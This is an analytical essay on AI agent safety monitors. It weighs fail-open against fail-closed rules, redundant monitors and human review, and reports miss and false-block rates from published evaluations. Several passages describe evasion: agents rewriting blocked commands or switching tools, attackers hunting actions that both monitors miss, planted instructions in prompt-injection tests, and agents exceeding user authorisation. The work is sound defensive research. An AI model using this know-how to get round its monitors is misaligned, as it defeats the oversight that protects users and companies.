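Each sensor trips falsely once in 25 years, and one in twenty of those trips has a cause that affects both sensors, so a shared cause trips both once in 500 years. Shared causes account for nearly all the false shutdowns in the last two designs, so making each sensor's independent faults rarer would hardly reduce them.

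In practice β may differ between the two kinds of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but can't make it close by mistake. A designer who has measured how often two devices fail together when needed still doesn't know how often they will trip together by mistake.

The standard remedy is diversity, which means doing the same job with different technology. For example, a plant can protect a tank with a mechanical relief valve instead of a second electronic system. The valve opens under pressure and needs no sensor or software. Torres-Echeverria (2009), in *Modelling and Optimization of Safety Instrumented Systems*, explains that identical spares protect against random failures, and diverse ones can also protect against failures with a common cause. However, diversity doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification, which affects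 every device built to it.

### Two monitors instead of two sensors

Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. IEC's lowest grade of safety function requires a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 10%, so a sensor with a 17% failure rate would not qualify. The comparison is loose, because PFD measures equipment failure and the 17% is mostly bad judgement. Still, it is a reason to consider a second monitor.

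If either monitor can block an action, a harmful action gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, the miss rate falls to 0.17², or about 2.9%. But a harmless action has to pass both monitors, so false blocks rise to 1 − 0.996², or about 0.8%. If both monitors must agree to block an action, misses rise to 1 − 0.83², or about 31%, and false blocks fall to 0.004², or 16 per million harmless actions.

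Auto mode's two-stage design works like the second arrangement, which explains why its second stage cut false blocks but added misses.

Three monitors with two-out-of-three voting would miss about 7.7% of harmful actions and wrongly block about 0.005% of harmless ones. Both rates are lower than a single monitor's, but the three monitors would use up to three times as much computation.

These numbers all assume that the monitors err independently, which is unlikely if they are built on the same AI model. Because they share the same training, one will often miss a disguised command that the other misses. Suppose that when one monitor errs, the other makes the same error half the time. If either can block, the miss rate is then 8.5% instead of 2.9%. If both must agree, false blocks are 0.2% instead of 0.0016%, more than a hundred times as many. The drawbacks shrink too, with false blocks falling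 to 0.6% if either can block and misses falling to 25.5% if both must agree. A developer should therefore run both monitors on the same set of actions and count how often both err on the same one, because multiplying their separate error rates could be badly misleading.

Choosing models from different companies would probably make shared errors rarer but wouldn't eliminate them. If both monitors apply the same written policy and the policy omits a danger, both are likely to allow it. A different model also can't make up for a missing fact, as the two-worlds proof showed. The closest thing to a mechanical relief valve is a sandbox like the one Codex uses. It doesn't interpret any text, so a persuasive explanation that misleads the reviewer has no effect on it.

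Voting can also reduce the number of false shutdowns caused by failing closed. Lundteigen suggests that when one of three voting devices has a known fault, the system can switch from two-out-of-three to one-out-of-two voting, so that either remaining device can trigger a shutdown. The equivalent for monitors is to count a missing verdict as a vote to block. Suppose each monitor times out on 1% of actions. A single monitor that fails closed would then stop about 1.4% of harmless actions, counting both timeouts and false blocks. Three monitors under two-out-of-three voting would stop only about 0.06%, because one timeout is no longer enough to block an action. This figure again assumes that the monitors fail independently, which may not hold if all three run on the same provider's servers, where one outage can disable them all.

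### Where the analogy fails

A sensor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) grows with the time since its last test, because hidden faults accumulate. Halving the interval between tests halves the PFD of a single sensor. Testing a monitor twice as often won't make it better at judging commands, but regular tests can still reveal monitors that have stopped working unnoticed, perhaps because a software update disconnected them. A developer can check for this by submitting a harmless imitation of a forbidden action and seeing whether the monitor blocks it.

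The simplified formulas suit random hardware faults such as wear and corrosion, which occur at unpredictable times. Software bugs and design mistakes, which engineers call systematic faults, cause the same failure whenever the same conditions return. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to contribute more than random ones to actual failures in plants, so the formulas are a simplification even there. The problem is greater for AI monitors, because a monitor that misjudges a command once will often misjudge it again, and its error rate depends heavily on which commands the agent proposes. A miss rate measured on file deletions may be a poor guide to the miss rate on database changes.

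The largest difference is that an agent or an attacker, unlike high pressure in a tank, can adapt to the safeguard. An agent may rewrite a blocked command or reach the same result with another tool. An attacker can search for the kinds of action that both monitors miss and use only those. The 2.9% miss rate would then offer little reassurance, because it describes ordinary harmful actions, not ones selected to get through.

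*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* considers a plant where engineers expect the reactor to overheat no more than once a year. If an intruder makes it overheat every day, the extra wear may invalidate the safety analysis, even though every protective device works as designed. An intruder can also disable the safety function itself. With agent monitors, an attacker may want the false shutdown, and could plant text that makes a monitor block a company's routine work. If either of two monitors can block an action, the attacker has a second monitor to trigger.

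## When is blocking the cheaper mistake?

Extra monitors make uncertain verdicts rarer, but the failure rule for those that remain still risks either a miss or a false block. Which risk has the lower expected loss depends on the chance p that the action is harmful, the loss H if a harmful action runs, and the loss B if the monitor blocks a harmless one.

### The break-even probability

Letting the action run costs pH on average. Blocking it costs (1 − p)B on average, since a block does damage only if the action was harmless. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

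pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B/(B + H).

Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor times out on an action and a false block costs $5, about five minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. If the action would cost $5,000 when harmful, blocking is cheaper on average once the probability of harm exceeds 5/5,005, or about 0.1%. If it would cost $100,000, that threshold drops to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

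Now suppose that one in 5,000 of the agent's actions is harmful, and that 10,000 of them time out at random. On average, two of those will be harmful. If each harmful action costs $5,000, failing open costs $10,000, which is less than the roughly $50,000 that failing closed costs in false blocks. If each costs $100,000, failing open costs $200,000, and failing closed is cheaper. But the calculation should use the base rate for the kind of action being checked. If one deletion in 100 is harmful, as in the earlier example, a monitor should fail closed on deletions at either cost.

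The formula is a special case of a rule in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which is to estimate how likely each possibility is and choose the option with the lowest expected cost. That option may not be the one that suits the most likely possibility. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, and one that approves a legitimate payment earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, while refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 because the customer is annoyed. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. A monitor could similarly estimate H from the action itself, such as from the size of a payment or the number of records a command would delete.

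Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Suppose deleting "old-exports" would save $5 in storage. A designer can count that as a $5 loss from blocking or as a $5 gain from allowing. Counting it both ways raises B to $10 and doubles the threshold.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what treatment does for the sick, the harm is what it does to the healthy, and treating corresponds to blocking. They warn against counting the same uncertainty in both the probability and the outcome. For an agent, p might be the chance that the folder holds the only copy of the invoices. If a designer also reduces H because the folder may hold duplicates, they lower the estimate twice for the same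 doubt.

The formula doesn't always favour blocking. If the agent proposes revoking a password that has leaked onto a public website, a false block could let an intruder in. Suppose B is therefore $2,000, and revoking a password that was still needed would cause $200 of disruption. The threshold is then about 91%, and a monitor that times out should let the action run.

### How a missing verdict changes the odds

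A random fault leaves p at the base rate, as in the earlier timeout example, but p is higher if harmful actions time out more often than harmless ones. If they are 20 times as likely to time out, p rises from 0.02% to about 0.4%. That is above the 0.1% threshold for a $5,000 loss, so the monitor should fail closed. Of 10,000 timeouts, about 40 would be harmful, and letting those 40 run would cost about $200,000.

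At those prices, failing closed becomes cheaper once harmful actions are about five times as likely to time out as harmless ones. If the loss is $100,000, failing closed is cheaper as long as harmful actions are at least a quarter as likely to time out as harmless ones.

A developer can estimate this ratio without waiting for real accidents by sending the monitor a few hundred harmful test actions and a few thousand harmless ones. If 20% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless actions time out, the ratio is 20. Deliberate attacks could raise the ratio.

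The reason a verdict is missing also matters. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists reasons why an input may look unlike a model's training data. A sensor may have broken, the world may have changed, the training data may never have covered the case, or somebody may have designed the input to mislead the model. Only deliberate deception clearly points to harm. A single command that times out while the monitor returns verdicts normally on the commands around it is more suspicious than a general outage, and the failure rule can treat the two differently.

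Even a monitor that answers can be uninformative about harm. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a rule-based monitor that withheld agents' answers when they looked suspicious. The agents worked with simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. The monitor reduced wrong answers mainly by withholding more answers, and did no better than withholding the same number at random. If a monitor's "unknown" is no more informative than random withholding, it leaves p at the base rate, just as a random fault does.

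Scores near the threshold need a correction for the base rate. Suppose a developer trains a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture. Elkan proves a formula for converting such scores to a different base rate, provided that nothing else about the actions has changed. In terms of odds,

true odds = odds from the score × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds).

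If one real action in 5,000 is harmful, a score of 0.48 means a real probability of harm of about 0.018%, and a score of 0.9 means only about 0.18%. With B at $5, the monitor should block at scores above about 0.83 when the possible loss is $5,000 and above 0.2 when it is $100,000, so a band of "uncertain" scores around 0.5 would be in the wrong place for both.

### Asking a person

A monitor can also pass the decision to someone else. The mathematical treatment goes back to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A classifier with a reject option may decline to classify an input and take a fixed penalty instead. Franc, Prusa and Voracek explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) that the best rule is to decline whenever the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds that penalty.

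A monitor choosing between allowing and blocking an action should pick whichever has the lower expected cost. Suppose it can also ask the user, who always answers correctly, at a cost of 50 cents, or 30 seconds of their time. If blocking a harmless action costs $5 (B) and allowing a harmful one costs $5,000 (H), the monitor should allow actions whose probability of harm (p) is below 0.01%, block those above 90%, and ask about everything in between. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a study of general practitioners, describes a similar middle range in medicine. A doctor does nothing when the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats at once when it is above an upper one, and orders more tests when it is between them.

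Real reviewers make mistakes. Let r be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful actions that they reject, and let c be the cost of the question. If the reviewer approves every harmless action, asking costs c + (1 − r)pH on average. It beats allowing the action only if

r × pH > c.

Asking must also have a lower expected loss than blocking, so c + (1 − r)pH must be less than (1 − p)B. The expected loss from blocking is never more than B, so asking is never worthwhile when c is greater than B.

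Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and a tired one catches 20%. With B at $5 and c at 50 cents, the expected costs per action are:

| Chance and size of loss | Allow | Block | Ask an attentive reviewer | Ask a tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02%, $5,000 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $0.60 | $1.30 |
| 0.4%, $5,000 | $20.00 | $4.98 | $2.50 | $16.50 |
| 0.02%, $100,000 | $20.00 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $16.50 |
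| 0.4%, $100,000 | $400.00 | $4.98 | $40.50 | $320.50 |

With a tired reviewer, letting the least dangerous actions run and blocking the rest always costs less than asking. In the last row, asking even an attentive reviewer costs eight times as much as blocking, because one harmful approval in ten is too many when the stakes are that high. Asking when in doubt is therefore a poor rule for the most dangerous actions unless the reviewer is very reliable.

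The 90% figure is generous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) reports catch rates of 45% with a bare approval prompt and 76% with well-organised evidence. Reviewers also reject some harmless actions. If they reject one in ten of these, asking costs another 50 cents on average. In the first row, that makes allowing the action cheaper than asking even an attentive reviewer.

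Asking a human can cost far more than 50 cents. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance. The monitor refers doubtful cases to a human planner. At a setting that refers 5% of decisions when nobody is attacking, referrals add $1.33 to the average cost of a decision, or about $27 per referral. At that price, asking makes sense only if a false block is expensive, such as one that leaves a failing machine in service.

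The reviewer's catch rate also varies from one action to the next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) extend the reject option by replacing its fixed penalty with the reviewer's expected error on each case. They prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the reviewer's expected loss is the same in every case. In one of their examples, a model is bad at detecting an unpigmented form of melanoma, but the doctor is even worse, so the model's prediction should be used despite its low confidence.

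Similar cases arise with agents. The owner of the "old-exports" folder may know at once whether anyone still needs it, which the monitor can't look up, so the monitor should ask. The same person may have no idea what a long, encoded shell command does, and asking about it would probably produce a guess.

Asking can also tire the reviewer, which makes later answers worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who catches everything for the first 25 questions, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points per question until it reaches 20%. Under this model, asking becomes worse than allowing after 50 questions in the table's first row, and worse than blocking after about 36 in the second and third rows.

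In Turan's simulation, a monitor that referred 64% of actions to a reviewer who tires let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while one that referred everything let through 57%. These percentages won't carry over to ordinary work, because 83 of the 125 test actions needed approval or blocking, and Turan assumed the rate of tiring instead of measuring it. The direction of the effect follows from assuming that the reviewer tires, since a question about a harmless action can then use up attention needed to catch a dangerous one later.

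### How often should users check?

Monitors can also schedule questions in advance instead of waiting for a doubtful action. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modeled this in *When Should Users Check?*, presented at CHI 2026, a human–computer interaction conference. They first watched eight people supervise agents. Most waited for the result. If it looked wrong, they went back through the steps to find the first error, explained the correction and had the agent redo the work from there.

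The model chooses checkpoints that minimise the expected time for this process. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check at step j. Let k be the time to check the work, d the time to inspect one step while looking for an error, e the time to explain the correction and u the time for the agent to redo one step. If these times are the same at every step, the expected remaining time is

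T(i, j) = k + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)d + e + (j − m + 1)u + V(m − 1)].

Here m runs over the steps from i + 1 to j, and V(x) is the shortest expected remaining time once the user has confirmed step x. The algorithm starts from the last step, where the user always checks, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each earlier step. Each check takes time k, but checking less often leaves more steps to inspect and redo after an error.

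Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.54%. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but they made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late.

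The benefit in ordinary use is probably smaller than these savings, because every task in the comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would have had no errors, and checks before the end of those runs would only have added time. The benefit shrinks further as agents become more accurate.

For a monitor, the model's larger limitation is that it counts only time. In this model, permanently deleting a file is no worse than adding the wrong item to a shopping cart if both take equally long to redo. If one action in 5,000 is harmful, a schedule that minimises time would hardly ever include a check for harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. The threshold formula supports this, since a large H can justify a check even when p is tiny.

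### Robot monitors that cost more than they save

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether acting on a monitor's alarms is worthwhile. The monitors watch simulated robot arms and are designed to predict when a task is about to fail. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation at regular points during 1,562 attempts, 262 of which failed. They then restored many of these states and tried different responses from each one, such as continuing or having the arm release the object and back away. This produced 128,340 alternative endings.

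They calculated the cost of a third response, stopping and starting again, instead of simulating it. They measured cost in resets. Stopping an attempt and resetting the scene counts as one unit, and the running time of a successful attempt of median length counts as 0.1 units. A false alarm therefore wastes a reset and requires another attempt, while a correct alarm saves the time the robot would have spent failing.

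The main tests used two strong control models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which failed on 14% and 11% of tasks. None of the monitors tested was shown to cost less than never intervening. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had gone too long without moving, caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures but also stopped 7.25% of its successful attempts. It would have needed a false-alarm rate of about 1% to break even, and it added 0.0835 resets to the cost of each completed task. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate no higher than 2% to 3.3% to break even.

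With OpenVLA-OFT, a false alarm from this monitor wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, while a correct one saved only about 0.09 because it came more than halfway through the attempt. With B at 1.24 and H at 0.09, the threshold formula shows that acting on the alarms is worthwhile only if at least about 93% of them are right. By the published rates, about 66% of this monitor's alarms were right, which is well below that threshold.

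The usual measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. However, acting on their alarms did not beat never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. The comparisons overlap, so they are not independent tests, but they suggest that a detection score is a poor guide to whether a monitor should intervene.

The result depended on how often the robots failed and what the monitor did when it intervened. In three of six evaluations with deliberately weakened control models, including one where 34% of attempts failed, one monitor cost less than never intervening. Having the arm back away instead of resetting the scene cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but they still showed no benefit with the strong models.

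In all 262 failures, the robot ran out of steps without breaking anything. If each failure had also done damage worth a little over half a reset, and alarms had come early enough to prevent it, the stalled-arm monitor would have roughly broken even. When an agent is about to delete the only copy of a company's invoices, H may be a thousand times B, which would make an alarm worth acting on even if it is right only once in a thousand times. *RESCUE* is a better guide to monitors that interrupt an agent for wasting time than to monitors that prevent this kind of loss.

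### If nobody can price the harm

Often nobody knows H, such as the cost of leaking a customer's medical history. Rearranging the formula can help, since blocking is cheaper whenever H is greater than B(1 − p)/p, which is about $25,000 when B is $5 and p is 0.02%. A designer then only has to decide whether the leak would be worse than losing $25,000, which is much easier than putting an exact price on it.

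Franc and colleagues offer another way to set the threshold, which doesn't require assigning a penalty to each rejection. A designer can limit the average loss on accepted cases and accept as many as possible within that limit, or fix the share of cases to accept and minimise the loss on them. For a monitor, the limit could be one harmful action per 100,000 actions allowed. They prove that either approach leads to the same kind of rule as an explicit penalty, which accepts cases below some level of expected loss and rejects those above it.

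Choosing a target still involves a value judgement. If the target leads the monitor to block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.01%, that threshold implies that a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false block. If a false block costs $5 (B), the implied cost of a miss is about $50,000. A designer who thinks that figure is far too low should choose a stricter target.

If H has no upper limit, the threshold falls to zero, and the monitor should block every action that has any chance of causing harm, even opening a file, since a file may contain hostile instructions. If blocking could also lead to an unlimited loss, as it might when the agent is trying to stop an attack, the formula gives no answer because both sides are infinite. Companies can limit H by restricting what the agent can reach. An agent with a $500 spending limit cannot lose $100,000 through payments, and a tested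 backup limits the loss from a deletion to the cost of restoring the files.

### If rare disasters dominate the average

H is an average, and a few disasters may account for most of it. Suppose 99 harmful actions in 100 cost $1,000 each and one costs $5 million. The average is about $51,000, and 98% of that comes from the disaster. If a company has logged 50 incidents, there is about a 61% chance that none was a disaster (0.99⁵⁰). In that case, it would estimate H at $1,000 and set the threshold at 0.5%, when the correct threshold is about 0.01%. If 0.02% of actions are harmful, its monitor would fail open when it should fail closed.

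The formula can handle rare disasters, but designers usually can't get the right value of H from a short incident log. They can do better by asking what each kind of action could destroy. Commands that can reach the production database should have their own H and their own threshold, even if none of them has ever gone wrong. Averaging them with edits to a draft document would make the monitor too lax with the database and too strict with the draft.

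Averages can also understate the harm of a single large loss. A $5 million loss may close a small company, which makes it worse than 5,000 losses of $1,000 spread over many years. In the medical version, Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A company could similarly count any loss it might not survive at several times its dollar value, which would lower the threshold for blocking and favour failing closed.

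### If false blocks lead people to loosen the rules

The $5 for a false block covers only the immediate interruption. Users may also switch off a monitor they no longer trust, just as plant operators may bypass a safety function. *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for separating an agent's reasoning from the software that carries out its actions, compares this to what happened with overly aggressive antivirus software.

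That cost belongs in B, and it can be large. Suppose one false block in 500 leads somebody to turn the monitor off for a month. During that month the agent proposes 20,000 actions, of which four are harmful, and the monitor would have stopped 80% of those four, or 3.2 on average. If each harmful action costs $5,000, turning the monitor off costs $16,000, which adds $32 to the cost of every false block. This raises B from $5 to $37 and the threshold to 0.73%, so the 0.4% chance of harm no longer justifies failing closed.

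A larger H doesn't solve this, because it also makes turning the monitor off more expensive. At $100,000 per harmful action, B rises to $645, and the threshold is still 0.64%. Whatever the value of H, each false block causes an average of 3.2/500, or 0.0064, harmful actions to run later. Blocking an action that has less than a 0.64% chance of being harmful therefore causes more harm than it prevents.

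This is a serious objection to failing closed everywhere, but it depends heavily on the one-in-500 figure, which is invented. If only one false block in 50,000 had this effect, the threshold for a $100,000 loss would be about 0.011%, and failing closed would still be right at the base rate of 0.02%. This effect is even less likely where users can't change the settings, as with OpenAI's rules for its own staff. If an agent can resolve a timeout by retrying a few seconds later, the user may never notice it.

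## How much harm gets through, and how much useful work is blocked?

Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from 2% to 81%, and its false-block rates from 0.4% to 35%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the agents were doing, and some from what the researchers counted as one error. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will perform at a company whose agents do different work.

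### What the developers measured

Anthropic published auto mode's first error rates in March 2026. In 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions, the false-block rate was 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for both stages together. The two stages together missed 17% of 52 harmful actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions and that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these.

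The false-block rate is fairly precise, because 10,000 calls put it between about 0.3% and 0.5% for this traffic. The miss rate is much less certain, since 17% of 52 is only nine actions. For x misses in n cases, with q = x/n and z = 1.96, a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) has the limits

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Nine misses in 52 cases give a plausible miss rate of 9% to 30%. This range assumes that the 52 actions are typical of harmful actions, but they are in the test because somebody noticed them. A monitor may do worse on harmful actions that people also overlook.

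The value of the second stage depends on how much a missed harmful action costs. The stage prevents false blocks on 8.1% of harmless actions, which saves about 41 cents per action if a false block costs $5. It also lets through another 10.4% of harmful actions. If one action in 5,000 is harmful, these extra misses cancel the saving when each causes a loss of about $19,500. Above that figure, the first stage alone would cost less by this calculation, but blocking one harmless action in twelve would probably lead many users to turn the monitor off.

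Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to send private data to outsiders, many of them disguised. The two stages together missed 5.7% of these, about a third of their miss rate on the real actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer figures from a study that mainly tested how carefully people read approval prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 11%. The larger sample narrows the interval for the miss rate to 9–13%, but these commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many of the 52 real actions were harmful only because the user hadn't agreed to them.

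Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for the same announcement. Anthropic then gave the monitor more facts, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The announcement gives no new false-block rate, so it is unclear whether the improved monitor also blocks more harmless work.

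The announcement also includes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models with no monitor, so the fact that none of the 720 succeeded in auto mode is weak evidence that auto mode stops attacks. The test is more informative about Codex. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, so the review and the sandbox together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement.

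OpenAI's own figures come from Trębacz and colleagues. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer checked 720 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Nobody labelled the denials as right or wrong, so the snapshot gives a denial rate of about 1% but no false-block rate. On a separate sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. The false-block rate on that sample was 0.9% if the users were always right, and lower if they had approved some things they shouldn't have.

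The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3% of those in which planted instructions led the agent to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The second rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, mainly because the reviewer rated some of the harm as too minor to stop. It scored 96.1% on a harder benchmark, but rejecting any one action in a harmful sequence counted as a success there, even if some of the damage had already been done. Trębacz and colleagues give no sample sizes for these tests.

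### The same monitor on different work

The 81% miss rate comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code on 128 requests where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, such as a request to clean up files that didn't fully specify which ones. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

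Some of these actions never reached the monitor, because auto mode exempts edits to files inside the project. Of the 160 actions it did review, the monitor blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these requests its verdict carried almost no information about whether the user had authorised the action. On Anthropic's own data, by contrast, the monitor was about 200 times as likely to block a harmful action as a harmless one.

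Ji and colleagues consider the two sets of results compatible because they come from such different work. Most of what employees do with a coding agent is plainly allowed, so a monitor can get nearly all of it right. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose cases near the boundary of what is allowed. A company whose staff give short, vague instructions should expect error rates between those in the two sets of results.

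In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) also found that error rates varied with the type of work. They replayed recorded agent runs through an open-source version of auto mode that used Claude Sonnet 5. On MonitoringBenchHonest, a set of system administration tasks, the monitor blocked 77 of 218 harmless runs (35.3%) and missed 26 of 199 attacks (13.1%). On LinuxArena, a set of software engineering tasks, it blocked 78 of 1,372 harmless runs (5.7%) and missed 3 of 145 attacks (2.1%).

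These rates count whole runs, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.4% per action. Even if the monitor wrongly blocked only 0.4% of actions, a run with about 109 reviewed actions would have a 35.3% chance of at least one false block. But run length can't fully explain the rates. The monitor mostly blocked file edits that the task description had explicitly allowed, and when the researchers gave it a written policy for each task, false blocks on the same runs fell to 14.7% and 1.7%. The policy didn't help it catch more attacks overall. Misses fell by one attack on the second benchmark but rose to 17.6% on the first, partly because the monitor sometimes allowed connections to addresses that the policy didn't list.

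Tether is a rule-based monitor that tries out each command in isolation and checks what the command did. It caught all 344 attacks in the comparison and blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The comparison favours Tether because it covers only runs in which Tether can follow every action, and because the researchers refined Tether's rules by checking them against runs from the benchmarks. Between a fifth and a third of the runs in each benchmark require judging content, such as whether new code in a permitted file is malicious, which Tether can't do.

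Some harm is also not visible in the command itself. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode running on an OpenAI model, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The monitor blocked only 3.9% of the safe versions, but mainly because it blocked very little overall.

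| Source of auto mode's results | Work | Misses | False blocks | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Employees' own sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 | Action |
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not published | Action |
| Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% | Action |
| Sistla and colleagues | System administration | 13.1% of 199 | 35.3% of 218 | Run |
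| Sistla and colleagues | Software engineering | 2.1% of 145 | 5.7% of 1,372 | Run |
| Wu and colleagues | Harm hidden inside a tool | 62.7% of 102 ended in harm | 3.9% of 102 | Task |

### Stricter settings and clearer rules

A developer can lower the miss rate by making a monitor stricter, but a stricter monitor can also block much more useful work. The system in *Parallax* blocked none of 50 ordinary development actions at its default setting and 18 of them (36%) at its strictest. Fifty actions are too few to show that the default setting wouldn't block useful work in everyday use, since a monitor that wrongly blocks 5% of actions would still have about an 8% chance of allowing all 50.

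Bans on whole types of action also block useful work. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched individual protections on and off in six coding agents over 2,500 trials. Cutting off the network reduced the success rate of attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but lowered the agents' score on legitimate tasks by 24.5 percentage points. A read-only mode reduced the attack success rate from 8.3% to 0.8% and lowered the task score by 34 points. A list of forbidden commands, which is a narrower restriction, reduced successful attacks without lowering the task score. Removing approval prompts raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%.

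Better instructions can sometimes reduce both missed harm and false alarms. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that score a proposed action against 23 rules, such as "permanently deletes data". When given a one-sentence definition of each rule, the eight leading models had false-alarm rates of only 1.2% to 2.7% per rule. But a false alarm on any one rule interrupts the action, so the models interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions.

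Beno then added examples of what each rule covers and what it doesn't. For one model, Jev 1.14, interruptions fell from 77 to 12 of 252 harmless actions (30.6% to 4.8%), while the share of rule violations it detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. Beno's company is developing a product based on this work, and AI models wrote the test actions, so the rates may not carry over to real sessions. But the improvement also appeared on new scenarios, where Jev's interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60. Many of the original errors seem to have come from rules with unspecified boundaries.

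### What blocking unknowns costs

Most studies don't separate harmless actions that a monitor misjudged from those it blocked because it couldn't classify them. Hossain and colleagues' monitor allows the two to be counted separately. It records which data went into which files, and returns "unknown" if the record is too incomplete to determine whether an action breaks the user's instructions.

They tested it as a gate that blocks violations and unknowns, using two small language models as agents for office tasks. When attackers had planted instructions in the material, the first agent carried out a harmful action in 52 of 120 runs without the gate and 6 with it. The second did so in 58 runs without it and 7 with it. The gate reduced useful work only slightly. Of 120 harmless runs, the first agent completed 104 without the gate and 100 with it, and the second completed 110 without it and 106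 with it.

A separate audit shows how much the treatment of unknowns contributed. Among 120 harmful actions, the monitor flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. Among 120 harmless ones, it wrongly flagged 5 and returned "unknown" for 2. The two failure rules would therefore give these results:

| Rule for unknowns | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 13 of 120 (10.8%) | 5 of 120 (4.2%) |
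| Fail closed | 7 of 120 (5.8%) | 7 of 120 (5.8%) |

Failing closed nearly halves the misses and adds only two false blocks. The balance is less favourable in ordinary use, where harmless actions are far more common. An "unknown" was three times as likely for a harmful action as for a harmless one. If one action in 5,000 is harmful, an "unknown" raises the chance of harm from 0.02% to about 0.06%. If a false block costs $5, blocking is justified at that chance when the possible loss is $100,000, but not when it is $5,000. Eight unknowns are too few to estimate the ratio well, but a developer could run the same audit on a larger scale.

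Failing closed blocks more useful work when the monitor has less evidence. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the activity record, the gate's treatment of unknowns reduced completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%, from 83.3% for the first agent with a full record. Harm barely increased, from 6 harmful runs to 8. Because the gate failed closed, the missing evidence mostly led to blocked work rather than harm. The company could recover that work by repairing its activity log instead of failing open.

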